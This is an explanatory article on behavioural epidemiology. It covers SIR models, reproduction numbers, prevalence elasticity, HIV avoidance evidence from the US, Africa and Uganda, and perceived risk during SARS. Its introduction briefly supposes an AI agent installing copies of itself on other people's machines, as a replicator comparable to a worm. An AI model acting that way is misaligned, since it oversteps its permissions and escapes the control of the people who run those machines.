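# Behavioural epidemiology: how avoidance slows epidemics and whether it could slow self-copying software

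## How an epidemic grows and where behaviour enters

Behavioural epidemiology studies how people's reactions to a disease change its spread. When an infection becomes more common, many people take more care, for example by seeing fewer friends, wearing a mask or using condoms. This is called avoidance, which covers any action an uninfected host takes to lower its own chance of infection. More infections lead to more avoidance, which then reduces infections. Researchers call this loop behavioural feedback. Economists took an interest in it during the AIDS epidemic, and their boldest claim, as stated in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999), is that "growth of infectious disease is self-limiting because it induces preventive behavior".

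The claim could also apply beyond disease. A replicator is anything that uses hosts to make copies of itself. Viruses are replicators, and so are computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without a person's help. An AI agent that installed copies of itself on other people's machines would be one too. The people who run those machines can also take precautions. Whether their precautions would hold back a self-copying program depends on how the loop works, and most of what we know about the loop comes from disease.

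### Prevalence, incidence and reproduction numbers

Prevalence is the share of a population infected at a given moment. Incidence is the number of new infections in a given period, such as a day. Prevalence can rise while incidence falls, because prevalence keeps rising as long as new infections outnumber recoveries.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody has changed behaviour. An outbreak can grow into an epidemic if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. R0 counts cases per case, so it does not measure how fast a disease spreads or how severe it is. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, where they criticise careless uses of the term. The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the same average at a given moment, after immunity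 and behaviour have taken effect. A vaccination campaign lowers Rt but not R0, because R0 is defined for a population with no immunity.

### The SIR model

The standard model of an epidemic goes back to a 1927 paper by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick. The SIR model moves people from susceptible (S) to infectious (I) to removed (R), where "removed" means recovered or dead. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, write it for a population of N people as three equations:

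dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term βSI/N is incidence, the number of new infections per day. The transmission rate, β, is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and multiplying it by S/N adjusts for the share who still are. The term γI is the number of people who stop being infectious each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The first equation subtracts new infections from the susceptible group, the second adds them to the infectious group and subtracts recoveries, and the third adds recoveries to the recovered group. Dividing the transmission rate by the recovery rate gives R0 = β/γ.

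Behaviour enters the model through β. Iwamoto (2021), in *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, splits β into the number of people one person meets per day and the chance that a contact between an infectious and a susceptible person passes the infection on. Multiplying these two numbers by the length of the infectious period gives R0. For an invented disease, suppose people have 10 contacts a day, each contact with an infectious person carries a 5% chance of infection, and an infected person stays infectious for 5 days. Then β is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per day, γ is 0.2 per day, and R0 is 10 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.5.

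An uninfected person acting alone can change the first two numbers but not the third. Staying at home reduces contacts, and a mask or condom reduces the chance of infection per contact. The third, the length of the infectious period, depends mostly on biology, though treatment can shorten it and isolating the sick has much the same effect.

R0 depends on how people behaved before the outbreak as well as on the germ. For measles, Delamater and colleagues trace the familiar range of 12 to 18 to American data from 1912–1928 and data from England and Wales from 1944–1979. A 2017 review found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3 across different settings. "Nobody has changed behaviour" therefore means that people have kept the habits of a particular place and time.

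### An epidemic in which nobody reacts

The invented disease now enters a town of 100,000 people who do not change their behaviour. Early on, with 100 people infectious and nearly everyone else susceptible, there are about 50 new infections a day (100 × 0.5) and 20 recoveries (100 × 0.2), so the number of infectious people grows by roughly 30% a day.

Growth slows because targets run out. An infectious person still meets ten people a day, but more and more of them are already immune. With behaviour fixed, Rt = R0 × S/N, and this falls to 1 when the susceptible share is 1/2.5, or 40%. By then 60% of the town has caught the disease. About 23% of the town, some 23,350 people, is infectious at that moment, and new infections and recoveries balance at about 4,670 a day each. From then on prevalence falls. (Daily new infections turn down sooner, when about 40% of the town has caught the disease.)

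At the epidemic's peak, more than 23,000 people are infectious. Each infects a little under one other person on average, so the disease keeps spreading and reaches 89% of the town before it dies out. Epidemiologists call the infections after the peak the overshoot, and here it amounts to 29% of the population.

The peak and final size of an epidemic can be calculated without a computer. *Epidemic interventions* (Gog and Hollingsworth, 2021) uses a classic shortcut that removes time from the equations. If S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, the quantity S + I − ln(S)/R0 stays constant throughout the epidemic, and since S starts near 1 and I near 0, the constant is 1. Prevalence peaks when S = 1/R0, at 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, which is 23% for R0 = 2.5. At the end I is zero, so S − ln(S)/R0 = 1, which gives S = 0.107 for R0 = 2.5, meaning that 89% of the population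 has been infected. A disease half as infectious per day that lasted twice as long would produce the same two percentages, but more slowly.

An R0 of 2.5 is close to early estimates for COVID-19. Gog and Hollingsworth cite 2.2, from a February 2020 analysis for the British government's advisers, and 2.87, from a meta-analysis published that November. But 89% was never a sensible forecast for COVID-19, because the model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that people are infectious as soon as they catch the disease, that immunity lasts, and that β stays constant. The last assumption matters most here. Iwamoto uses the constant-β epidemic only as a counterfactual, to measure what would happen without countermeasures, because people protect themselves whether or not a government tells them to. Models in which β responds to infections date back to 1978, according to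 *Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (Alutto, Cianfanelli and colleagues, 2025).

Epidemics that nobody tried to stop are rare, so the plain SIR model can seldom be tested fairly. The first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, was fairly close to an unchecked epidemic. In *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023) put R0 there at about 2.3, for which the model gives an overshoot of 29%. Antibody surveys implied 30%. The researchers think this suggests that a simple SIR model can approximate the wave, but they call their analysis rudimentary.

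The agreement is weaker than it looks. In the same data, Rt first reached 1 when only about 36% of the city had caught the virus, but the model with R0 at 2.3 predicts 57%. The model also predicts that 86% would eventually be infected, compared with about 66% in the data. If the estimates are roughly right, something besides the simple build-up of immunity was already lowering Rt, even in a city with few restrictions.

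### Three reasons for a falling Rt

Immunity is the first reason an epidemic slows, and the only one in the plain SIR model. It takes effect somewhat faster in real populations, because the people with the most contacts tend to catch a disease early and those who remain susceptible tend to have fewer contacts. Iwamoto lists this variation in contacts as a separate cause, and it may explain part of the gap in Manaus.

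Authorities can order people to change their behaviour, for example by closing schools or telling everyone to stay at home, and people can also choose to avoid infection themselves. Orders and choices both affect the number of contacts and the chance of infection per contact, so their effects are hard to tell apart in the data. Vaccination is harder to classify, because people may choose it out of fear of infection, but it works through immunity and so still protects them after the fear fades.

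It is often easy to rule out immunity as the main cause of a fall in the reproduction number. *Impact of Lockdown on the Epidemic Dynamics of COVID-19 in France* reports that the number fell from 3.2 before the spring 2020 lockdown to 0.47 during it. By 10 May about 3.7% of the population had caught the virus, not counting people who had recovered before April. That much immunity would lower the reproduction number only to about 3.1, and 85% of the country would have had to be immune for immunity alone to lower it to 0.47. The paper attributes the drop to the restrictions, but the figures show only that behaviour changed, not how much of the change people would have made anyway.

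More careful work faces the same difficulty. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, reconstructed the immune share of the Dutch population from antibody surveys and vaccination records. They then compared the observed Rt with the value expected without control measures, allowing for the seasons and new variants. The measures appeared to cut transmission by about 50% both in March and April 2020 and in January and February 2021, although the rules were stricter in the second period. One explanation they offer is that people went beyond the rules in the first wave, when non-essential shops "were open but empty". If so, part of the reduction attributed to the measures came from voluntary avoidance.

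A British survey recorded the effects of both orders and personal choices. Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*, questioned 1,356 adults in the four days after the government announced a lockdown on 23 March 2020. Of 271 restaurant visits planned for the preceding week, 118 did not happen because of a cancellation and 100 because the person decided not to go.

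### How large a response has to be

Suppose nobody is immune and people cut transmission by a fraction φ, through fewer contacts, safer contacts or both. The reproduction number becomes (1 − φ) × R0. Setting this equal to 1 gives the cut that stops growth:

φ = 1 − 1/R0

For R0 = 2.5, transmission must fall by 60% to stop the epidemic from growing. People in the invented town could achieve this by cutting their contacts from ten a day to four. They could also cut them to six and wear masks that lower the chance of infection per contact from 5% to 3.3%, because the two reductions multiply.

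| R0 | Peak prevalence with no reaction | Infected in the end with no reaction | Cut in transmission that holds Rt at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6% | 58% | 33% |
| 2.5 | 23% | 89% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 98% | 75% |
| 15 | 75% | nearly 100% | 93% |

The 60% in the last column is also the share of the town that had caught the disease when prevalence peaked, because immunity and avoidance each bring Rt down to 1 by preventing 60% of the infections that would otherwise occur. Immune people stay immune for as long as the model runs, but a town that has held Rt at 1 by avoidance alone is almost as susceptible as on the first day. If everyone went back to ten contacts, Rt would return to nearly 2.5.

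People can cut their contacts by this much, at least for a while and under orders. Jarvis and colleagues found an average of 2.8 contacts a day, down 74% from 10.8 in a survey from before the pandemic. With their starting R0 of 2.6, a cut of 62% would have been enough to stop the epidemic growing. They estimated that the reproduction number had dropped to 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.89). The estimate relies on what people recalled of the previous day and assumes that the chance of infection per contact stayed the same. Because the survey came a day after the lockdown announcement, it is much weaker evidence of what people would do unprompted than of what they can do.

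A response that falls short of the threshold still makes the epidemic smaller. If the town cut transmission by 30% from the beginning and kept it up, the reproduction number would start at 1.75. Peak prevalence would then be about 11% instead of 23%, and 71% of people would catch the disease instead of 89%. The required cut shrinks as immunity builds up. Once 30% of the town is immune, a cut of 43% is enough to hold Rt at 1.

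### The claim in four premises

Philipson's one line packs several claims together. For avoidance to restrain an epidemic without anyone ordering it, four things have to be true.

1. Perceived risk follows infections. Perceived risk is the danger people believe they face, which may differ from the true danger. If infections spread unseen, or the news arrives late, there is nothing for people to react to in time.
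2. People act on perceived risk. A frightened person may still have to go to work, and someone who thinks infection is unavoidable may see no point in taking care.
3. Their action lowers transmission enough. To stop growth in a population without immunity, "enough" means 1 − 1/R0. To lower the peak, less will do.
4. The action lasts long enough. Iwamoto notes that cheap changes in habit may become permanent but that most precautions cost too much, in money or in strain, for people to keep up indefinitely. Avoidance then mainly buys time, which is worth a great deal if a vaccine is on its way and a good deal less if nothing is.

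Any one of the four premises can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence. That evidence comes first from diseases, starting with HIV, and then from software, where the precautions are patching a machine, disconnecting it or refusing to run a program.

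## Prevalence elasticity and the evidence from HIV

Economists sum up the strength of behavioural feedback in one number. Prevalence elasticity is the percentage change in protective behaviour that follows a one per cent rise in prevalence:

prevalence elasticity = percentage change in protective behaviour ÷ percentage change in prevalence

Prevalence elasticity is positive when people protect themselves more as an infection spreads, zero when they ignore it, and negative when they take less care. Suppose 2% of the adults in a city have an infection and 20% use condoms. Prevalence then rises to 2.2% and condom use to 21%. Relative to their starting levels, prevalence has risen by 10% and condom use by 5%, so the elasticity is 0.5. The 5% rise in condom use is an increase of only one percentage point. Several published figures for HIV contain errors involving units of this kind.

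Many studies count risky acts instead of protective ones, so a protective response appears as a negative elasticity. Flipping the sign makes the direction comparable across studies but not the size, because the percentage change depends on which acts were counted. If condoms cover 20% of sexual acts, a 5% fall in unprotected acts (from 80% of the total to 76%) is also a 20% rise in protected ones (from 20% to 24%).

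HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, became the test case for these ideas because it spread for years without a vaccine or effective treatment, when avoidance was almost the only way people could protect themselves.

### What elastic behaviour would do to an epidemic

In Philipson's account, each person has a level of prevalence above which precautions become worth the trouble. These levels differ, so more and more people start to take care as an infection spreads, and growth slows. (The same reasoning leads him to doubt that private demand for vaccines could ever eradicate a disease.)

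Even a modest elasticity can end an epidemic's growth. Suppose exposure to infection falls by about 0.5% for every 1% rise in prevalence, so that it halves when prevalence quadruples. For a disease with an R0 of 2.5, growth stops once exposure has fallen by 60%, which happens when prevalence reaches about six times the level at which people began to react (2.5² = 6.25). Epidemics easily grow that much. But how widespread the disease becomes depends heavily on how early people react. If they start when prevalence is 0.1%, growth stops at about 0.6%, while the disease is still rare, but if they start at 10%, it continues until about 60% of the population is infected.

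Philipson's second prediction, that the infection hazard can fall as prevalence rises, needs a stronger behavioural response than his first. The hazard is the chance that a person who is still uninfected catches the disease in the next period. It is roughly proportional to prevalence multiplied by exposure. If behaviour never changes, the hazard rises with prevalence because a random partner is more likely to carry the infection. Even if a 10% rise in prevalence leads people to cut their exposure by 5%, the hazard still rises by about 4.5%. It falls only if exposure drops by a larger percentage than prevalence rises, which means an elasticity of exposure with respect to prevalence below −1. In Philipson's full version, the required drop is somewhat larger and grows as prevalence rises.

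He offers evidence from the San Francisco Men's Health Study, which interviewed unmarried men aged 25 to 54 every six months from 1983 to 1992. HIV prevalence among them rose slowly over those years, staying between about 38% and 44%, while the hazard fell from a few per cent per half-year to almost zero.

The hazard fell, as predicted, but by more than the rise in prevalence can easily explain. A move from 38% to 44% is a rise of 16%. For that to cut the hazard by nine-tenths, the elasticity of exposure would have to be about −17, which is far beyond anything researchers have measured. Men in San Francisco were reacting to much more than a small change in local prevalence, because they were also learning what the disease was and watching friends die of it. Philipson also concedes in a footnote that unobserved differences between people can produce a falling hazard. The men who took the most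 risks tended to catch HIV first, so those who remained uninfected would have had a lower average hazard even if nobody had changed his behaviour.

### Condoms and partners in the United States

Ahituv, Hotz and Philipson (1996) were the first to estimate a prevalence elasticity for AIDS, by comparing American states in *Responsiveness of the Demand for Condoms to the Local Prevalence of AIDS*. They used a national survey that had followed the same young people since before the epidemic, and sorted 8,924 respondents, observed when they were 25 to 27, by the prevalence of AIDS in their home state. In 1984, condom use showed no clear difference by prevalence. In the quarter with the least AIDS, 8.5% of respondents had used condoms in the past month, compared with 9.8% in the quarter with the most. By 1990 the figures were 12.0% and 19.4%.

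Two findings suggest that fear of infection explains the gap. Married men, who had less reason to worry, did not respond to local AIDS prevalence. An earlier version of the paper, *Will the AIDS Epidemic be Self-Limiting?* (Ahituv, Hotz and Philipson, 1994), also found that condoms were replacing other contraceptives, including some that prevent pregnancy better. People who only wanted to avoid pregnancy would have been unlikely to give up a more effective method.

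The paper's best-known number is a hundred times too large. Its abstract gives the effect of a 1% increase in AIDS prevalence on condom use as "up to 50 percent" for the most responsive groups. At that rate, four successive 1% increases would multiply condom use by five, and nearly everyone in the worst-hit states would have been using condoms. The largest estimate in the table that Philipson reprints is about 0.5, and it is labelled an elasticity in the table's title. A 1% increase in prevalence was therefore associated with an increase of about 0.5% in condom use in the most responsive group. The average elasticity for all men and women in 1990 was 0.085, though it reached 0.217 in the states with the most AIDS. *HIV and Rational risky behaviors*, a systematic review by Guillon and Thuilliez (2015), makes the same mistake by reporting 0.0848 as 8.48%.

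With an elasticity of 0.085, a doubling of AIDS prevalence raises condom use by about 6%, for example from 15% of people to 16%. This weak response can still add up when cases multiply many times over, as they did in the 1980s. Ahituv and his colleagues attribute more than half of the rise in condom use among young adults in the second half of that decade to the growth of AIDS.

Prevalence here means the cumulative number of reported AIDS cases per 100,000 people, which includes people who have died and leaves out everyone who carried HIV without symptoms. This may be the right measure of what people reacted to, since neighbours and reporters could see AIDS but not HIV. But because symptomless infections went unnoticed, visibility (the fraction of true infections that hosts learn about and react to) was low, and the response delay (the time between a rise in infections and the change in behaviour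 it causes) could last years.

The San Francisco men faced far higher prevalence, and they responded more. Auld (2006), in *Estimating Behavioral Response to the AIDS Epidemic*, followed individuals in the men's health study from 1984 to 1990 and estimated that an average man reduced risky behaviour by about 5% when local prevalence rose by 10%. By the arithmetic above, that response is enough to eventually stop an epidemic from growing, but not enough to make the average man's hazard fall.

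Men's responses to prevalence varied widely with their level of sexual activity. Guillon and Thuilliez report Auld's estimates for men two standard deviations below and above the mean level. When prevalence rose by 10%, the less active men changed partners 8.2% less often and were 9.5% less likely to have any risky partnership. If those two reductions multiply, their hazard of infection fell despite the higher prevalence. The more active men changed partners only 1.1% less often and were about as likely as before to have a risky partnership.

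This matters because active people account for most of the contacts. Suppose 90 men have two partners a year and ten men have twenty. If the first group cuts back by 8% and the second by 1%, the average man has cut back by 7.3%, but the number of partnerships has fallen by only 4.3%. The effect on infections would probably be smaller still, since the active men are also more likely to be infected. Auld's average therefore overstates how much the response slowed transmission. With data from only one city, it is also hard to tell whether the men were responding to prevalence or to the death toll, the news or the advice from health officials, because all of these changed together in San Francisco.

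People can also avoid infection by choosing safer partners, which data on condom use and partner numbers don't capture. Philipson cites an estimate, from another San Francisco survey, that people with HIV were more than twice as likely as others to have a partner with HIV. This sorting cut new infections by about a third compared with random pairing. A man who kept the same number of partners but chose them more carefully would count as unresponsive in most of these studies.

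### When behaviour also causes prevalence

Oddly, the estimated elasticities in the American survey were negative in 1984 and 1986, so people in states with more AIDS were, if anything, less likely to use condoms. Philipson takes the figures to be consistent with the view of health officials that low condom use had helped AIDS to spread, and does not think that AIDS made people careless.

This is reverse causation, and it affects every simple comparison of places with more and less HIV. Suppose people in one town have one new partner a year and people in another have three. HIV takes hold in the second town, and its residents are alarmed and cut down to two. A researcher who then surveys both towns finds more partners where there is more HIV, and may conclude that people do not react to the disease, even though residents of the second town have cut their number of new partners by a third.

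The usual remedy is an instrument, meaning something that changes prevalence but has no other connection to sexual behaviour. Oster (2007), in *HIV and Sexual Behavior Change*, used distance from the virus's origin. HIV spread outwards from central Africa, so places farther away tended to get it later and had less of it by the late 1990s. Oster used each region's distance from a point in the middle of the Democratic Republic of the Congo to predict its HIV prevalence, then tested whether people took fewer risks where predicted prevalence was higher. Because the prediction uses only geography, a region's sexual habits cannot have influenced it.

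The method fails if people near the origin already behaved differently before HIV arrived. No surveys from that time could settle this, so Oster looked at people over 35, most of whom had come of age before the epidemic was widely known. The share who had had sex before marriage was not clearly related to distance from the origin. This check does not account for how long each region has had HIV. Regions near the origin have had it for longer as well as having more of it, so people there have had more time to change their behaviour, and the estimates may partly measure how long HIV has been present.

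The 2007 results, which covered nine countries, were weak. A doubling of HIV prevalence lowered the share with several partners by 0.6 percentage points among both single men and single women, and neither estimate was statistically significant. The drop is small relative to the men's base of 11.2%, but it is a third of the women's base of 1.8%.

The published version, *HIV and sexual behavior change* (Oster, 2012), has more data and reaches a firmer conclusion. It found that simple comparisons hid a response, and that the instrumented estimates showed less risky behaviour where HIV was more common. Guillon and Thuilliez report the size of this response, from surveys in 14 countries. Among married people, a doubling of prevalence lowered the chance of having several partners by about 1.8 percentage points. Unmarried people responded less.

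Oster argues that people changed so little because avoiding HIV is worth less to those who expect to die early of something else. She compares a man who expects to live another eleven years with one who expects another fifty. If HIV kills ten years after infection, the first man loses one year of life and the second loses forty. Consistent with this, she found larger responses where there was less malaria, and among young women in places where fewer of them died in childbirth. She found no sign that people in places with better knowledge of the epidemic had changed their behaviour more.

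Few studies have reliably measured how strongly people respond to HIV prevalence. Guillon and Thuilliez screened 12,545 articles published between 1990 and 2013 and kept 167 quantitative studies of how people respond to the risk of HIV. In 93 of them, or 56%, at least one significant correlation linked higher risk to more cautious behaviour. But most of the studies asked people how much risk they felt they faced, and 79% collected data at only one point in time. Only ten used an objective measure of risk, such as prevalence. Seven of the ten supported a behavioural response, and only one, Oster's 2012 study, measured the elasticity directly while dealing properly with reverse causation.

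The reviewers argue that the evidence is stronger than this suggests. Reverse causation biases estimates towards finding no response, so a study that still finds one has probably understated it. That is a fair point about reverse causation, but other biases can exaggerate the response. If governments campaign hardest where HIV is most common, people there may use condoms because of the campaign, and a researcher will wrongly attribute this to prevalence.

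Some researchers avoided this problem by studying an outcome that could not spread the virus. The review describes American data from 1981 to 2005 in which a 10% rise in AIDS prevalence among women was associated with a 7% to 8% fall in the abortion rate. Abortions do not affect HIV prevalence, so the negative relation is hard to explain by reverse causation. But the abortion rate is a crude measure of unprotected sex, and the review counts this as indirect evidence. Birth rates have proved a worse measure. Three studies of fertility and HIV in Africa reached different conclusions, perhaps because an epidemic that kills children and adults also changes how many children people want.

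### Experiments with information

People respond to perceived risk, which researchers can vary randomly without changing prevalence. Doing so rules out reverse causation and tests whether people act on their beliefs about risk, separately from whether those beliefs track prevalence.

*Learning from Others' HIV Testing* (Godlonton and Thornton, 2013) used an experiment in rural Malawi that gave people randomly chosen rewards for collecting their HIV test results in 2004, so the share of people who learned their results varied by chance between villages. Most people there overestimate how common HIV is, and they came to attribute fewer local deaths to AIDS as more of their neighbours learned their results. Two years later, condom use with the current partner was about 3.8 percentage points lower for every additional ten percentage points of neighbours who had learned their results. (Guillon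 and Thuilliez print this as 38 points, but the coefficient they list, −0.382, gives 3.8.) The number of people with several partners did not rise significantly.

As perceived risk fell in this experiment, so did protection. The experiment does not provide a prevalence elasticity, because it varied how many people knew their status, not how many were infected. But it is among the best evidence that beliefs about risk affect behaviour, and it shows that accurate information can make people less careful.

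Information can also change which partners people choose. In a Kenyan experiment by Pascaline Dupas, teenage girls in 71 of 328 schools learned how HIV rates differ by men's age, with older men much more likely to be infected. Teenage pregnancies fell by 28% as girls moved from older partners to boys their own age. Oster notes that the total number of partners rose, so anyone who counted only partners would have judged the programme a failure.

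In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020) gave information about survival to a random group of people aged 45 and over in Malawi, where people tend to be too pessimistic about how long they will live. A year later, the group was less likely, on average, to have risky sex. Participants did not come to expect longer lives for themselves, so the published version, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*, rules out having more years to lose as the main cause. They had learned that people with HIV now live longer, which makes a potential partner more likely to be infected. They also came to believe that HIV passes more easily than they had thought, although they already overestimated this and the lesson had not covered it.

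### Fatalism

People who are already very frightened may take less care as their perceived risk rises, because infection seems unavoidable or already present. In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, Kerwin (2022) uses a short model to show that this response, called fatalism, can be rational.

Let x be the risk of infection that a person attaches to each sexual act, and n the number of risky acts, including past ones and any that the person cannot avoid in future. The person then believes their chance of ending up infected is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. Their next decision depends on how much one more act adds to this chance. The numbers below are for someone with four exposures that cannot be undone.

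| Believed risk per act | Believed chance of infection from four exposures | Added by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 34% | 6.6 points |
| 20% | 59% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 94% | 3.1 points |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 0.01 points |

Up to a point, the riskier a person believes each act to be, the more reason they have to avoid a fifth. Past that point, they think they are so likely to be infected by the other four that the fifth hardly matters. Kerwin puts the turning point at a believed risk per act of x = 1 − e^(−1/n), which is 63% for one act and 22% for four. Above that level, more fear encourages people to take risks, and reassurance should make them more careful.

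Many Malawians believed the risk was far above those levels. The true risk from one unprotected act with an infected partner is about 1 in 1,000, and the median person in Kerwin's sample overstated it by a factor of nearly a thousand. The school textbook mentioned the transmission rate once, in a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex. Educated people also overestimated national prevalence. In interviews for *Global discourses and experiential speculation*, Malawian graduates put it at anything from 20% to "60-something percent", when the official estimate for adults was 12%.

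Kerwin ran the trial in the Zomba district of southern Malawi from August to December 2012. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 adults in 70 villages. In half of the villages, they explained that a person who has regular unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year. One to four months later, they reached 1,292 of the participants again. Those who had heard the explanation estimated the risk per act at under 40% on average, compared with 74% in the other villages.

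On average they also had about 11% more sex, the usual response to a lower perceived risk. Among the most fearful tenth, however, sexual activity fell by 49%, or about 0.8 acts a week, while among the other nine-tenths it rose by about 15%. The fearful group also became about 25 percentage points more likely to get an HIV test, as one would expect of people who no longer assumed they knew the result.

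The result for the most fearful tenth is based on what 112 people told interviewers. It holds under many changes to the analysis, including the use of a yes-or-no measure of whether someone had had sex in the past week. Kerwin registered the trial, reported in *Testing for Fatalism* (2020), eight years after it ended, which would normally raise the suspicion that the analysis was chosen after the results were known. But the main outcome and the measure of fear had both appeared in a paper written before the trial, which weakens this objection.

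The evidence for the mechanism is less clear. Kerwin measured fear by multiplying people's estimates of the risk per act with an infected partner and the share of attractive local people who have HIV. When the two estimates are analysed separately, only the second produces the fatalistic pattern, perhaps because nearly half of the sample gave the same answer, 100%, for the first. People who had been more sexually active reacted more strongly, as the model predicts. But people who thought they might already have HIV did not react clearly more strongly than those who were sure they didn't have it. Kerwin concludes that most of the fatalism concerned future exposures that people saw no way to avoid.

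Fatalism can change the sign of the prevalence elasticity. People may take precautions when an epidemic begins but give up on them as cases mount, and their behaviour then speeds up the spread of the disease. The Malawian trial gives no evidence that this happened in the population as a whole, since nine people in ten reacted in the usual way. The danger of such a reversal is greatest for infections that are incurable, hard to detect in oneself and believed to be very contagious.

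### Risk-taking after treatment and preventive drugs

From 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into a treatable one. The drugs made infection less harmful but not less common. If people weigh the danger of sex against its pleasures, they should take more risks when the danger falls.

Some evidence suggests that better HIV treatment led to more unprotected sex. Guillon and Thuilliez describe a study of gay men in San Francisco between 1994 and 2002, which estimated that the new treatment raised the probability of unprotected anal sex by about 8% among men who had previously taken an HIV test. In Scottish gay bars, men who said they worried less about HIV because of better treatment had 38% higher odds of unprotected sex with casual partners. The Scottish evidence is weaker because men who had already taken the risk may have persuaded themselves afterwards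 that HIV was less of a worry.

Treatment also changes the relationship between prevalence and danger. It raises prevalence by keeping infected people alive, but a large trial reported in 2011 found that treating the infected partner cut transmission by 96%. Exposure to treated partners would have to increase 25-fold to cancel out that reduction. In the 1990s nobody knew this, and uninfected people could reasonably see the growing number of survivors as a threat. One American study used differences between states in how easily poor patients could get the drugs. Where more people with HIV received treatment, uninfected people in general had fewer partners, but men with high-risk habits did not. Auld had found the same difference between cautious and active men in San Francisco.

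The newest evidence on whether people take more risks when they are protected comes from pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that uninfected people take to prevent HIV. *A Decade of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)* reports that several randomised trials of the drug's efficacy found no increase in the risks that participants reported taking. This finding is less reassuring when a trial uses a placebo, because participants do not know whether they are protected and so have little reason to take more risks.

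Studies of people who know they are taking PrEP have had mixed results. A recent randomised trial in Dakar, *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, found no evidence that PrEP reduced condom use. Being offered PrEP and taking it both appeared to make women somewhat more likely to use condoms with their last three clients. The clinics told the women to keep using condoms because PrEP does not protect against other infections, so the result applies to PrEP combined with this advice.

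*HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* followed young Black and Hispanic men who have sex with men in Los Angeles during periods on and off pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), and associates the drug with about 2.5 more condomless partners over six months. Their rate of gonorrhoea and chlamydia did not rise, possibly because they were also tested more often and so treated sooner. A review of studies from West and Central Africa, *HIV Preventive Measures’ Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, likewise reports that in four countries men who used PrEP more also had more anal sex without condoms. Neither result comes from a randomised comparison, and men may start taking PrEP when they expect to take more risks.

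Even where the rebound is real, it need not cancel the benefit. If a drug blocked 90% of infections and its users then had 50% more unprotected sex, their risk of HIV would be 0.1 × 1.5, or 15% of what it was before. The rebound matters more for infections that the drug does not prevent, and for people who do not take the drug but become less careful because they have heard of it.

### The dispute over Uganda

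People most often cite Uganda as proof that behaviour can turn back an HIV epidemic. Prevalence among adults peaked at about 15% in 1991 and fell to about 5% in 2001, according to the 2006 article *Was the “ABC” Approach Responsible for Uganda's Decline in HIV?*. ABC stands for abstinence, being faithful and using condoms. Surveys recorded large changes in sexual behaviour around the time prevalence peaked. Between 1989 and 1995, the share of men with one or more casual partners fell from 35% to 15%, and the share of women from 16% to 6%.

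Edward Green and colleagues argued in 2006 that these changes had brought the epidemic down, and that the most important was a fall in casual and multiple partnerships. Ronald Gray and colleagues contested that account in a published reply. The question is hard to settle partly because prevalence falls when infected people die, which makes it a poor measure of success against a fatal disease.

On a rough calculation, deaths could account for nearly all of the recorded decline in prevalence, but only if very few new infections replaced those who died. If new infections had stopped completely in 1991 and 10% of infected people had died each year, prevalence would have dropped from 15% to about 6% by 2001, and lower still as uninfected young people reached adulthood. With as many new infections as deaths, prevalence would have stayed close to 15%. The disagreement is therefore about why incidence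 fell, and the decline in prevalence is not enough to resolve it.

Incidence would probably have fallen somewhat even without changes in behaviour, because HIV had already infected many of the people with the most partners. The evidence that behaviour also contributed is the agreement between different kinds of records. *Changes in sexual behaviour* (Kirby, 2008) compared seven kinds of evidence, including models of the epidemic, newspaper reports, several sets of surveys and the number of condoms shipped to Uganda. All seven were consistent with people first having fewer partners outside long-term relationships and later using more condoms with their remaining casual partners. The shipping records are useful because they do not depend on people's answers about sex, which are unreliable, especially after years of campaigns telling people how they should behave.

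It is much harder to say why Ugandans changed their behaviour. They saw many deaths, but they also heard a great deal from government prevention programmes in the same years. The Ugandan evidence supports the claim that avoidance can be large enough to matter across a whole country, but it does not give a prevalence elasticity, because nobody can separate the response to the disease from the response to the campaign.

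Caution also lasted better in some age groups than in others. *Is sexual risk taking behaviour changing in rural south-west Uganda?* followed a rural population from 1993 to 2006, after the worst of the epidemic had passed. Young people's behaviour was still becoming safer by several measures, but some kinds of risk-taking increased among middle-aged and older adults, who had lived through the peak.

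## Perceived risk and actual risk in the SARS outbreak of 2003

Unlike HIV, which spread unseen for years, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was easy to notice. This new pneumonia, caused by a coronavirus, usually put people in hospital, and during the outbreak of 2003 the news reported fresh case counts almost every day. *SARS-related Perceptions in Hong Kong* (2005) gives a worldwide total of 8,422 cases and 916 deaths. Although the disease was rare, millions of people in Hong Kong and Taiwan changed their habits within weeks. They were responding to perceived risk, which had diverged widely from the actual risk.

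### Where beliefs about infection come from

Funk, Salathé and Jansen (2010), in *Modelling the influence of human behaviour on the spread of infectious diseases*, classify models of behaviour by the information people act on. Global information is available to everyone, for example through television or a health ministry. Local information comes from a person's own social or physical surroundings. Either kind can be prevalence-based, meaning it relates directly to how common the disease is, or belief-based, meaning it can spread and change independently of infections.

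| | Prevalence-based | Belief-based |
|---|---|---|
| Global | A newspaper prints the national number of cases | A television report repeats the false claim that a vaccine causes autism |
| Local | Someone hears that two neighbours have the disease | Someone's friends all say that clinics are dangerous |

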